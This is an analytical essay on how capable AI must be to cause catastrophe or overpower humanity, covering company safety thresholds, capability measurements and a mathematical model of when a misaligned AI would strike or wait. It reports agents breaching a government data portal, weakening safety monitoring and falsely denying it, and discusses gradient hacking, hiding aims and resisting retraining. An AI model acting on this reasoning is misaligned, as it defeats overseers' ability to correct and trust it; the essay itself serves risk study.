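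An AI with wide access would need even less capability. In 2010, simple high-frequency trading programs contributed to a crash that briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off US shares. The programs could do this without great intelligence because people had already connected them to the market.

The first AI able to take over might be barely able to do it. Humans are a rough analogy, since evolution works in small steps and the first species capable of building a technological civilisation was probably not much more intelligent than it needed to be. If AI also improves in small steps, and greater capability is harder to produce, a system barely able to take over should appear before a vastly superhuman one. This would be partly good news, because such a system would have weaknesses, and defences that a superintelligence could easily foresee might stop it.

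But AI developers, unlike evolution, may take large steps. A company gains little from training a model 1 percent larger than its last one, so it may make the next one several times larger and jump well past the minimum. An AI might also need less skill to improve itself than to overpower humanity, in which case it could become much stronger before acting, if it were willing to risk waiting. The low-edge argument is therefore better evidence about the first AI that could take over than about the first that would try. Even an AI that fell short might have what the researcher Kaj Sotala calls a *major strategic advantage*, enough to do catastrophic damage to society with or without dominating it.

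### Thresholds and fast copying

MIRI thinks AI may abruptly become able to overpower humanity. One reason, given in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of its online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that a system's behavior can change greatly at a threshold even when its underlying workings stay the same. In a pile of uranium, neutrons set off reactions that release more neutrons. The chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one successor on average and runs away if each produces slightly more, though the physics is the same. Similarly, a human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger, but only humans have gone to the moon. By comparison, AI models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in GPT-2 to an unofficial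 estimate of 1.8 trillion in GPT-4.

MIRI suggests that AIs might cross a capability threshold by gaining better long-term memory or by building smarter AIs in a feedback loop. It admits that nobody knows where such thresholds are and, like Harms, thinks the main argument doesn't depend on them.

MIRI's other reason is that AI can be copied quickly. Training a person takes decades, but a company that has one working AI can immediately run as many copies as its hardware allows. MIRI estimates that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* concludes that once AIs were smart enough for a million copies to take over, a million copies would soon be running. Those copies could use existing factories, robots and DNA laboratories until they had built something better.

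The copying argument is the stronger of the two. If the recent hardware estimates are right, a million copies is no longer very many, so a new model might run at dangerous scale on the day a company releases it. Skill and coordination would then be the main remaining limits on AIs. The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker because larger brains alone did not get humans to the moon, which also took many thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. MIRI itself notes that AIs have had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so acquiring these may not give them the same jump in ability that it gave humans.

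### Power that comes from society

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace emphasized how much people's abilities depend on accumulated knowledge. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. If society makes most of the difference, being smarter than any one person isn't enough for an AI to overpower humanity. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though they included the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

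Power also depends on things other than intelligence, such as money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty, which AIs may lack. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which is an advantage but not enough to put them in charge. Owners would probably keep the proceeds of their AIs' work, and employers might not hire AIs they didn't trust. In some fields, such as long-range weather forecasting, it may not be possible to do much better than people already do.

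People will have AI tools as well. An AI artist would have been much faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person using the image generators of late 2022. On this view, the capability an AI needs to overpower humanity rises as people's tools improve, although an AI that acts on its own would keep an advantage in fast-moving situations.

Some of Grace's points support Karnofsky's argument. If power comes from large societies that share what they learn, then hundreds of millions of cooperating AIs could plausibly have it. Grace thinks AIs' ability to take over probably depends on how much mental work they can do in total and how much of it they can direct to their own ends. She also guesses they would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. Her objections therefore apply mostly to a rapid takeover by a few somewhat superhuman AIs. She concluded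 that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Limiting power instead of capability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that debates about AI should focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They think the term "intelligence" only confuses matters. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate.

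Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. In the danger they describe, growing capability first gives AIs more power, and that power then leads to a loss of human control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they try to ensure that powerful AIs have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into stopping capable AIs from gaining so much power.

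They would do this largely with methods from other engineering fields. An AI would get only the access its task requires (*least privilege*). Auditors would examine it before release, monitors would watch it in use, and automatic circuit breakers would stop it if it passed a set limit. Designers would make its actions reversible where they could. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want most of this anyway, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable, and they want regulation to reinforce it. If they are right, no level of capability is enough by itself to overpower humanity.

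They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought chance limits how well anyone can do at either task, and that people are already close to the limit.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that there was no reason to put the ceiling at human level. It gave the example of forecasting, where professional pundits might have seemed as good as anyone could get in 1980. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later found "superforecasters" who beat the previous best, and teams with better software then beat them. In response to the objection that intelligence is too vague to compare, the group cited a tongue-in-cheek paper that "proves" no machine can be larger than a person because size has no single definition, even though a jumbo jet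 is clearly larger.

The group also doubted that people would be so careful about access. Hospitals have been slow to adopt complex prediction tools, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without any institution arranging it. The most eager users, such as AI companies, may matter more than the cautious ones. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this would not make AI a normal technology.

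The two sides disagree less about control than they seem to. The AI Futures Project considers control invaluable while AI is near human level, and in its scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. The project expects the same methods to fail later, and compares them to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. Against such an opponent, an organisation also needs to know that its staff are loyal.

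Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability doesn't automatically become power, which is why access and countermeasures can change how capable an AI must be to overpower humanity. But their methods only work if people use them, and Greenblatt's expectation that companies will give better AIs more freedom looks at least as plausible as theirs. A sufficiently capable AI might also take access that nobody had given it.

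### Taking over while still needing people

AIs could take control of the world and still depend on people to keep their machines running. To kill everyone and survive, they would have to be what Cotra calls *self-sufficient AI*, with enough chips, robots, factories and power plants to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. They would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, build data centres and repair everything that broke.

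In January 2026, Cotra wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. AIs that wiped out humanity before one existed would also destroy themselves. But she thought it plausible that AIs could take over earlier and keep firm control while people did essential physical work.

The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks self-sufficiency is much further away. In a 2026 discussion, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he estimated less than a 10 percent chance of it within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. Six years earlier he had seen delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still hadn't. Humanoid robots have clumsy hands and would need frequent repairs, and much of the necessary knowledge isn't in textbooks. If every semiconductor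 worker vanished and left the machines behind, Lee thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra replied that companies would profit from training AIs on this kind of work, and that robots' limited intelligence probably holds them back more than their bodies do. Very advanced AIs might also do without humanoid robots by inventing microscopic machines that copy themselves. She agreed that robot hands and production figures were worth watching. Lee said that rapid growth in cheap, reliable humanoid robots would shorten his forecast.

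A more gradual measure is how many people the AIs still need. Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. Cotra and Lee discussed a halfway stage in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI directs their work. Lee thought this might become possible a decade or more before AIs were fully self-sufficient. He thought it would still take tens of millions of people, and hoped they would refuse. Cotra was more worried about the point where thousands or hundreds would be enough, because a hostile AI might then get by with a few people it had coerced or won over.

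An AI that took over while it needed tens of millions of workers would have a strong reason to keep them alive and obedient, which Bales calls domination. The workers would also have some bargaining power. Slow progress in robotics therefore makes early extinction less likely, and probably raises the upper edge. It protects much less against takeover, since human rulers have always depended on the people they ruled.

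In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes AI production *supremacy*, a stage well past bare self-sufficiency at which the industries that make and run AI would produce more if people stopped taking part, just as a chess program gains nothing from a human partner. She expects every country to depend on a fully automated military by then, and says it would be "trivial" for AIs to take over. The upper edge is probably no higher than that, unless people could rely on some of those AIs to defend them.

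| Where the edge might be | What this assumes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Below human level at many tasks | A few superhuman skills and wide access are enough | AIs with superhuman hacking skills and wide access repeatedly fail in realistic tests because they plan badly |
| Human level, in very large numbers (Cold Takes) | Copies are cheap, coordinate well and find servers safe from shutdown | The first human-level AIs are scarce and costly, or AIs from different companies readily expose each other's plots |
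| A sudden jump at an unknown level (If Anyone Builds It) | Small improvements can have huge effects, and copying is immediate | AIs do most AI research for years while capabilities rise only steadily |
| Far above people who have AI tools (Grace) | Power comes mostly from society, and people's tools keep pace | A small group of AIs outperforms large human organisations that have the best tools |
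| No fixed level, because access decides (Knight First Amendment Institute) | People limit what AIs can do, and the limits hold | Companies routinely give AIs wide access with little monitoring, or AIs often get around the limits |
| AI production supremacy (Planned Obsolescence), as an outer limit | AIs can take over easily once human work adds nothing | AIs gain lasting control of a large organisation or a state while people still do essential work, which would put the edge lower |

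## What AI can do before it could take over

An AI well below the upper edge of the middle regime could still kill a great many people. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala says such an AI would have a *major strategic advantage*, the power to put society at catastrophic risk. Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and cause ten million or more deaths. An AI that released an engineered virus, killed 50 million people and was then shut down would have had a major strategic advantage. It would not have had a decisive one, which is the power to dominate the world.

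### The skills a catastrophe requires

People worry about superintelligence because they assume it would have every skill a takeover requires. Sotala points out that an AI with only those skills would be just as worrying. He calls them *crucial capabilities* and gives social manipulation, cyber warfare and biological warfare as examples. An AI that could design pathogens might cause a pandemic even if it could not run a small shop and so was not a superintelligence. Some object that intelligence has no single scale. Sotala replies that an AI only has to be ahead of people on the scales that matter for doing damage.

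How capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe depends on people's defences and on the AI's position, just as the capability needed for takeover does. Sotala notes that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence, and the same would be true of an AI with that authority.

An AI could get into such a position without escaping. People might release one to make money or commit a crime, or because they trust it, think it deserves freedom, or are dying and have nothing to lose. An AI that is officially confined could also effectively run a company if its advice had never been wrong, since few managers would risk their jobs by ignoring it.

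Causing a catastrophe usually takes several steps, and the hardest may have little to do with the AI's best skill. Someone who has a design for a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials, practical experience and a way to spread it. A crucial capability is therefore less dangerous than it looks unless the AI, or a person using it, can complete every step.

### Damage that builds up

A catastrophe that leaves most people alive can still make a worse one more likely. Sotala suggests that it could weaken governments' ability to plan and cooperate, so that the next out-of-control AI does more harm. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any single disaster on that scale.

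On the usual view, which Kasirzadeh calls the *decisive* hypothesis, an existential catastrophe from AI is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence turning on humanity. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event sets off a collapse from which it cannot recover. People usually treat most of these disruptions as ethical or social problems, including manipulation, disinformation, leaks of personal data, discrimination, mass surveillance and lost jobs. Each does limited harm, but markets, governments and public trust depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread to the others, which can then make the first failure worse.

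Suppose that people distrust every broadcaster because of forged recordings, trading agents have caused several market crashes, and cyber attacks regularly close hospitals. A disputed election or a bad flu season might then do far more damage than it would today. This could happen even if no AI sought power or was close to being able to take over.

The hardest part of the accumulative hypothesis to believe is that the collapse would be permanent. Societies repair damage. After the 2010 crash in US shares, for example, regulators introduced rules that pause trading when a share's price moves too far. The hypothesis requires damage to outpace repair for a long time, and the fact that systems depend on one another doesn't show that it would. The hypothesis is more convincing as an account of how people could become easier to overpower. A society that cannot agree on what is happening would be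 slow to respond to a rogue AI, so its takeover threshold would fall even if AI stopped improving.

### Obedient AI and seizures of power

An AI that does exactly what its owner wants could also help bring about a dictatorship. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought. Anyone trying to seize power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse. When hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AIs that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that check.

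Leaders might openly build AIs loyal to them personally and put those AIs in charge of military drones. Someone at an AI company might train a hidden loyalty into a model that governments and armies later adopt. Or a few people might have sole use of AIs far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

This route probably requires less capable AI than a takeover by AIs alone, because the plotters already have legal authority, money and control of the hardware, which a rogue AI would have to obtain. It would still be difficult while armies consist mostly of people. Better alignment would only partly reduce the risk, and could increase it if it produces AIs that obey whoever controls them.

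### The companies' thresholds

AI companies have defined capability levels for some of these dangers and attached safeguards to each level. Anthropic's are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect in July 2026. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, *High* capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while *Critical* capability could open up new ones.

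| Area | Level | What the AI can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic: non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Filters on dangerous requests and answers, exceptions for trusted users, constant testing for ways around the filters, protection against theft of the model |
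| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic: novel weapons | Stand in for the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | The same protections over a wider range of uses, and advice to governments on early detection |
| Cyber attack | OpenAI: High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit flaws that matter in practice | Security controls, protection against misuse before outside release, and probably protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use |
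| Cyber attack | OpenAI: Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Not specified in 2025; in August 2026, isolated testing, limited network access, stronger protection of the model and monitoring of all its work as an agent |
| Autonomy | Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Published reports on the AI's abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk |
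| Automated AI research | OpenAI: High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Security controls |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic: automated R&D | Replace all the company's researchers and engineers, or help to double the pace of AI progress | Logs of all critical AI development, checks on the AI's behaviour, ambitious security research, outside review |

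Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyber attack and automated AI research, and adds harmful manipulation. On autonomy, it addresses an AI that understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. The framework calls for stronger protection against model theft at higher capability levels.

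No company has a threshold for every route to catastrophe. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework, and in 2025 it was still studying long-range autonomy and the ability of an AI to copy itself without help. Only Anthropic's policy covers seizures of power from inside a company at any length. It recommends that every developer limit what insiders, including the chief executive, can do with AI that can automate research.

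The companies also set their thresholds at roughly the level of harm that Sotala had in mind. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, according to a World Health Organization estimate. An AI past that threshold could give a well-funded group something close to a major strategic advantage, though the AI itself might not have one.

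A company doesn't necessarily stop development when its model crosses a capability threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. It dropped that general promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In a close race, crossing a threshold mainly obliges Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards and explain itself publicly.

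OpenAI's Critical level had a different weakness. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework's 2025 version did not specify how the company would respond to a Critical model. This left OpenAI to work out much of its response only when a model approached that level.

### Weapons and cyber attack in late 2026

Anthropic sells its strongest model in two versions. Claude Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cyber security, and anyone can use it. Claude Mythos is the same underlying model, offered to approved organisations working in those fields. In *Claude Fable 5*, the safety report (or "system card") for the June 2026 versions, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but found this much less clear than for earlier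 models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

That is good evidence, though not proof, that AI has passed the lower threshold. Nobody can ethically test whether a novice with an AI's help would succeed in killing people, so companies rely on quizzes, expert judgement and trials of parts of the process. They also apply safeguards as a precaution when they can't rule out a capability. The higher threshold is harder to track because its definition has changed. Anthropic revised it in May 2026, shortly before the release of Fable 5. Later models are stronger in many areas, so we should be even less confident that they fall short of the higher threshold.

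One of the clearest results in AI cyber attack comes from cryptography. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital documents that is meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves its key strength, which is usually measured in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the number of bits cuts that work by far more than half. The model took 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing. According to PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

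HAWK was not in use, so the attack harmed nobody and probably prevented later harm. It shows that a model can find a serious mathematical flaw that specialists had missed, at a price many criminal groups could afford. It doesn't show that the model can break into a power company by itself, because the model had a researcher's help and did not have to choose a target, get in, stay hidden or do damage.

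OpenAI's Critical level is about that kind of independent attack. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was then developing. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It tightened security, put monitors on all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal uses of Astra that didn't yet meet the new rules. The announcement doesn't show that Astra had reached Critical, and the finding came from only a few days of preliminary tests, though companies have a commercial reason not to announce such things lightly. So High cyber capability looks well established, but whether models have reached Critical is an open question.

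Safeguards greatly limit what most users can do with these models. When Fable 5's filters detect cyber work, they pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, so users get roughly the older model's performance on those tasks. Someone who stole the underlying model would face no such limit, which is why so many of the thresholds are paired with protection against theft.

### How much AI can do alone

The nonprofit METR, which tests advanced AI, measures autonomy by the length of the tasks an AI can finish. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. That length is the AI's *time horizon*. A model with a two-hour time horizon finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may take more or less than two hours, and it may fail at some tasks that people do in ten minutes.

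In March 2025 METR put the time horizon of the best public models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have reached just under seven hours by the end of 2026. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has at least kept up with that trend.

In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Using very long tasks means paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one, and if a model finishes nearly everything in the test, the result is only a minimum estimate of its ability. This makes it harder to judge how dangerous models are as that judgment starts to matter more.

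The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary paid work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

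A rise from one project in 40 to about two in five within 13 months is a reason to distrust confident claims about what AI will be unable to do next year. But the best model still fell short on most of the projects. A freelance project also comes with a clear brief and a client who wants it to succeed, while a plot against humanity would face opponents trying to find and stop it, and one mistake might reveal it. The index is therefore better evidence about economic usefulness than about the ability to take over.

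### The agent incidents of 2026

Agents have also done things that nobody wanted. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In June one agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

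ABC News reported two further disclosures on 20 October. In both cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be benign over-persistence, in which an agent tries too hard to finish its task, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

None of these incidents shows an agent trying to gain lasting power. OpenAI also chose which cases to publish, and nobody can calculate a rate from the 19 cases without knowing how many millions of tasks its agents carried out. But an agent can do damage without hidden aims. If it will break into a government system or weaken its own monitoring during ordinary work, its developer has less control over it than the developer thought.

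The delay in the Medicare case may matter more than the breach. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI concerns sabotage that people cannot undo, which, under its policy, generally means sabotage nobody notices. If OpenAI discovered the breach quickly but was slow to tell Australia, it failed to meet its ethical and legal duty to disclose. But a more capable agent with worse aims might have had months to act undetected if OpenAI took that long to notice the breach.

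Over the same period, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It said it did so because it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber security tests.

The argument behind that estimate appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It includes these claims:

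1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The last claim is modest. If it is right, monitoring and restrictions are a useful second line of defence but should not be relied on alone to prevent a global catastrophe. Most of the reassurance comes from believing that the models are not very good at deception and have no serious hidden aims. Anthropic acknowledges that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and may recognise tests more often than it expects. Either could make the evidence for the other claims look stronger than it is.

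### Automated AI research

AI meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, with automation plausibly a large part of the reason and further acceleration likely to follow.

Doubling the pace of progress is harder than it may sound. Suppose computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for ninefold progress overall. At double the pace, one year brings two normal years of progress, which is 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, since twice the effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

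In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. By August, its public position was that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic considered it plausible in the private version of its Risk Report that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

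The evidence that AI could meet the threshold the other way, by fully replacing staff, is weaker. Anthropic tests whether a model could substitute for its researchers, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) compares the results. An unreleased model scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. But Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, scored 54.8 percent, so a gap of a few points means little. The scores also don't measure the share of the staff's work that a model could do.

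Outsiders know less about OpenAI's position. Its Critical level for self-improvement includes a "superhuman research-scientist" agent, a phrase that is open to a lot of argument. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* complains that self-improvement was the only tracked area with no outside evaluators in the GPT-5.5 system card. The complaint is fair, because a company that profits from continuing should not be the only judge of whether it has reached a level that might require it to stop.

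### Which thresholds AI has crossed

AI has very probably crossed the thresholds for help with known biological and chemical weapons and for High cyber capability. It is uncertain whether AI has crossed the thresholds for novel weapons, Critical cyber capability and automated AI research, and for each of these a leading developer or an outside reviewer has found it hard to conclude that the best models fall below the threshold. On autonomy, it seems at least plausible that widely trusted agents could carry out serious sabotage if they tried, and the case that they won't depends heavily on their goals.

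These systems are therefore in the middle regime. They have probably reached the usefulness threshold for some work, since the HAWK attack cheaply exposed a dangerous flaw in the scheme before anyone relied on it. It is less clear whether they have reached it for alignment research, which is much harder to check.

The public evidence does not suggest that AI has reached the takeover threshold, but no test measures this directly. Low estimates of catastrophic risk don't show that AI is below the threshold, because they are also based partly on the expectation that AIs won't try to take over. They could therefore stay low for some time after AIs became able to do so. The incidents also leave it unclear whether AI has reached the scheming threshold. If an agent weakens its monitoring and then denies having done so, it may be hiding an aim, or it may only be giving the answer most likely to let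 it finish the task.

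## Whether a misaligned AI would strike, wait or bargain

A misaligned AI that is far too weak to take over has nothing to gain by trying, and a superintelligence could hardly fail. An AI between these levels has a harder choice. Suppose it has one chance in five of overpowering humanity. If it acts now, it will probably fail, and its developer will probably delete it. If it waits for better odds, its developer may change its aims or replace it first. It might instead reveal that it is misaligned and ask for something in return for its help.

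Bostrom's treacherous turn assumes that a clever AI will wait. Waiting makes sense for an AI that expects to still exist later with the same aims, but few AI systems can count on either.

### Why waiting is risky

Further training is the most obvious danger to a misaligned AI, because it could change what the AI wants. For example, an AI might want to fill the universe with some pattern that means nothing to people. If training made it want a different meaningless pattern, its developer might never notice, but by the AI's present standards everything would be lost.

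Training might leave a schemer's aims unchanged. A schemer gets good scores by working out what its trainers reward, whatever it wants in the long run, so rewarding high scores wouldn't push its aims in any particular direction. But its aims could still drift as training adjusts other parts of the network. An AI might try to protect them by manipulating its own training, which researchers call *gradient hacking*. This looks very difficult. A superintelligence could presumably do it, but the weakest AI able to take over might not be able to, and would then have a reason to try to take over before its aims changed.

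An AI that waits also faces dangers from outside training. A rival may release a better model, the company may run out of money, or its board may dismiss the chief executive and cancel the project. These risks are probably smaller in any given year, but the AI can do less about them. Human defences may also improve while it waits.

### A model of when to act

A simple model shows the trade-off. Let p(t) be the chance that a takeover succeeds if the AI acts after t years, and let λ be its yearly risk of losing the opportunity, whether through retraining, replacement or anything else. The chance that it still has the opportunity after t years is e^(−λt), so its overall chance of winning is

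p(t) · e^(−λt).

This is highest when p′/p = λ, where p′ is the rate at which p is rising. So the AI should wait as long as the yearly percentage growth in its chance of success exceeds λ.

As an invented example, suppose the AI's chance of success after t years is p = t/(t + 4), which is 20 percent after one year and 50 percent after four. The chance grows at a proportional rate of 4/(t(t + 4)), which is 80 percent per year when t = 1 and 33 percent per year when t = 2. If λ is 0.5, this rate equals λ after about a year and a half, so the AI acts then, with a 27 percent chance of success. If λ is 0.1, it waits about 4.6 years and acts with a 54 percent chance.

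| λ | Chance of losing the opportunity within a year | When the AI acts | Chance of success at that point | Overall: never acts | Overall: tries and fails | Overall: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 4.6 years | 54% | 37% | 29% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1.5 years | 27% | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| 2 | 86% | 5 months | 10% | 59% | 37% | 4% |

The real curve might be very different from this one. But whenever an AI's chance of success grows quickly at first and then more slowly, a greater risk of losing the opportunity makes it act sooner and with worse odds. A company that replaces its models every few months should therefore expect attempts to come sooner and succeed less often.

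Better defences can also lead the AI to make its attempt sooner. If it expects its chance of success to peak in two years and then fall as people secure their computers, it should act before the decline, even if it is safe from retraining. This is a weak argument against better defences, because the attempt would still have worse odds than one made against no defences. But the risk of an earlier attempt is a reason to be especially watchful just before a major improvement comes into use.

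The column for AIs that never act may be the most worrying. When λ is 0.5, more than half of the misaligned AIs lose their chance to act before they take it, and their developers may never learn that anything was wrong.

### What could change the timing

The model assumes that the AI reasons well about its own future. But an AI can be good at predicting the world and bad at deciding what it owes to its future versions, because training gives it a lot of practice at finishing tasks and hardly any at judging whether to act before its aims change. This counts against the view that any AI with more than about a 5 percent chance of disempowering humanity must be a good planner, and that reckless attempts would therefore come only from AIs too weak to be a serious threat. Some AIs would probably strike too soon and others would wait too long. If many AIs have the opportunity, the first attempt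 will tend to come from one that is unusually impatient or overrates its chances.

An AI also may not mind if its aims change. People's values shift over a lifetime, and few people try hard to prevent it. An AI that was similarly relaxed about its aims changing would have less reason to hurry, and perhaps less reason to seize power at all.

The AI's choice also depends heavily on what it expects from its successors. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes three ways in which an AI could benefit from a later one's takeover. The later AI might happen to want the same things, it might reward the earlier one for helping, or the earlier one might secretly train it to share its aims. Redwood Research doubts that any of these is very promising. An AI that cares about its own survival gains nothing from a successor that merely shares its tastes, and the two AIs can't agree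 on a reward in advance because one of them doesn't exist yet. To secretly align a successor, the AI would have to solve the alignment problem that the company failed to solve, with less feedback and while hiding its work.

Even modest sympathy for a successor could lead an AI to wait longer. Suppose that losing its opportunity to a successor is worth a fifth as much to the AI as winning, while a failed attempt is still worth nothing. With λ at 0.5, the AI would wait about two and a half years instead of one and a half, and would have a 39 percent chance of success when it acted. Developers who vary their training between generations would make such sympathy less likely. This would make it harder for AIs to work together across generations, but it would also give each of them more reason to strike early.

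The AI's attitude to risk makes no difference in the basic model, because the AI either wins or gets nothing. It matters once outcomes in between are possible. An AI that only wants to keep a few servers running might much prefer a secure, modest income to a one-in-four chance of ruling the world. Hardly any humans try to conquer the world, and the main reason is surely that work, trade and persuasion get them most of what they want at far less risk. An AI of roughly human ability might choose these methods for the same reason.

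These options depend on how people respond. An AI that admits to having different aims today can expect its developer to retrain it. *Against Coercion* (2026) asks readers to imagine waking up as a highly intelligent being whose designers will destroy it unless it shares their values. The author would feel mistrust above all. An AI might not feel mistrust, but it would still have a reason to hide its aims.

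### Failed attempts as warning shots

A *warning shot* is a visible, survivable failure or attack by an AI that reveals a larger danger. Early arguments about AI risk often assumed there would be no warning shots. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, that assumption is weaker now that AI abilities have proved so uneven. The timing model supports this, at least for AIs in a hurry. Failed attempts outnumber successes by about nine to one when λ is 2 and by nearly three to one when λ is 0.5. When λ is 0.1, failed attempts are slightly rarer than successes.

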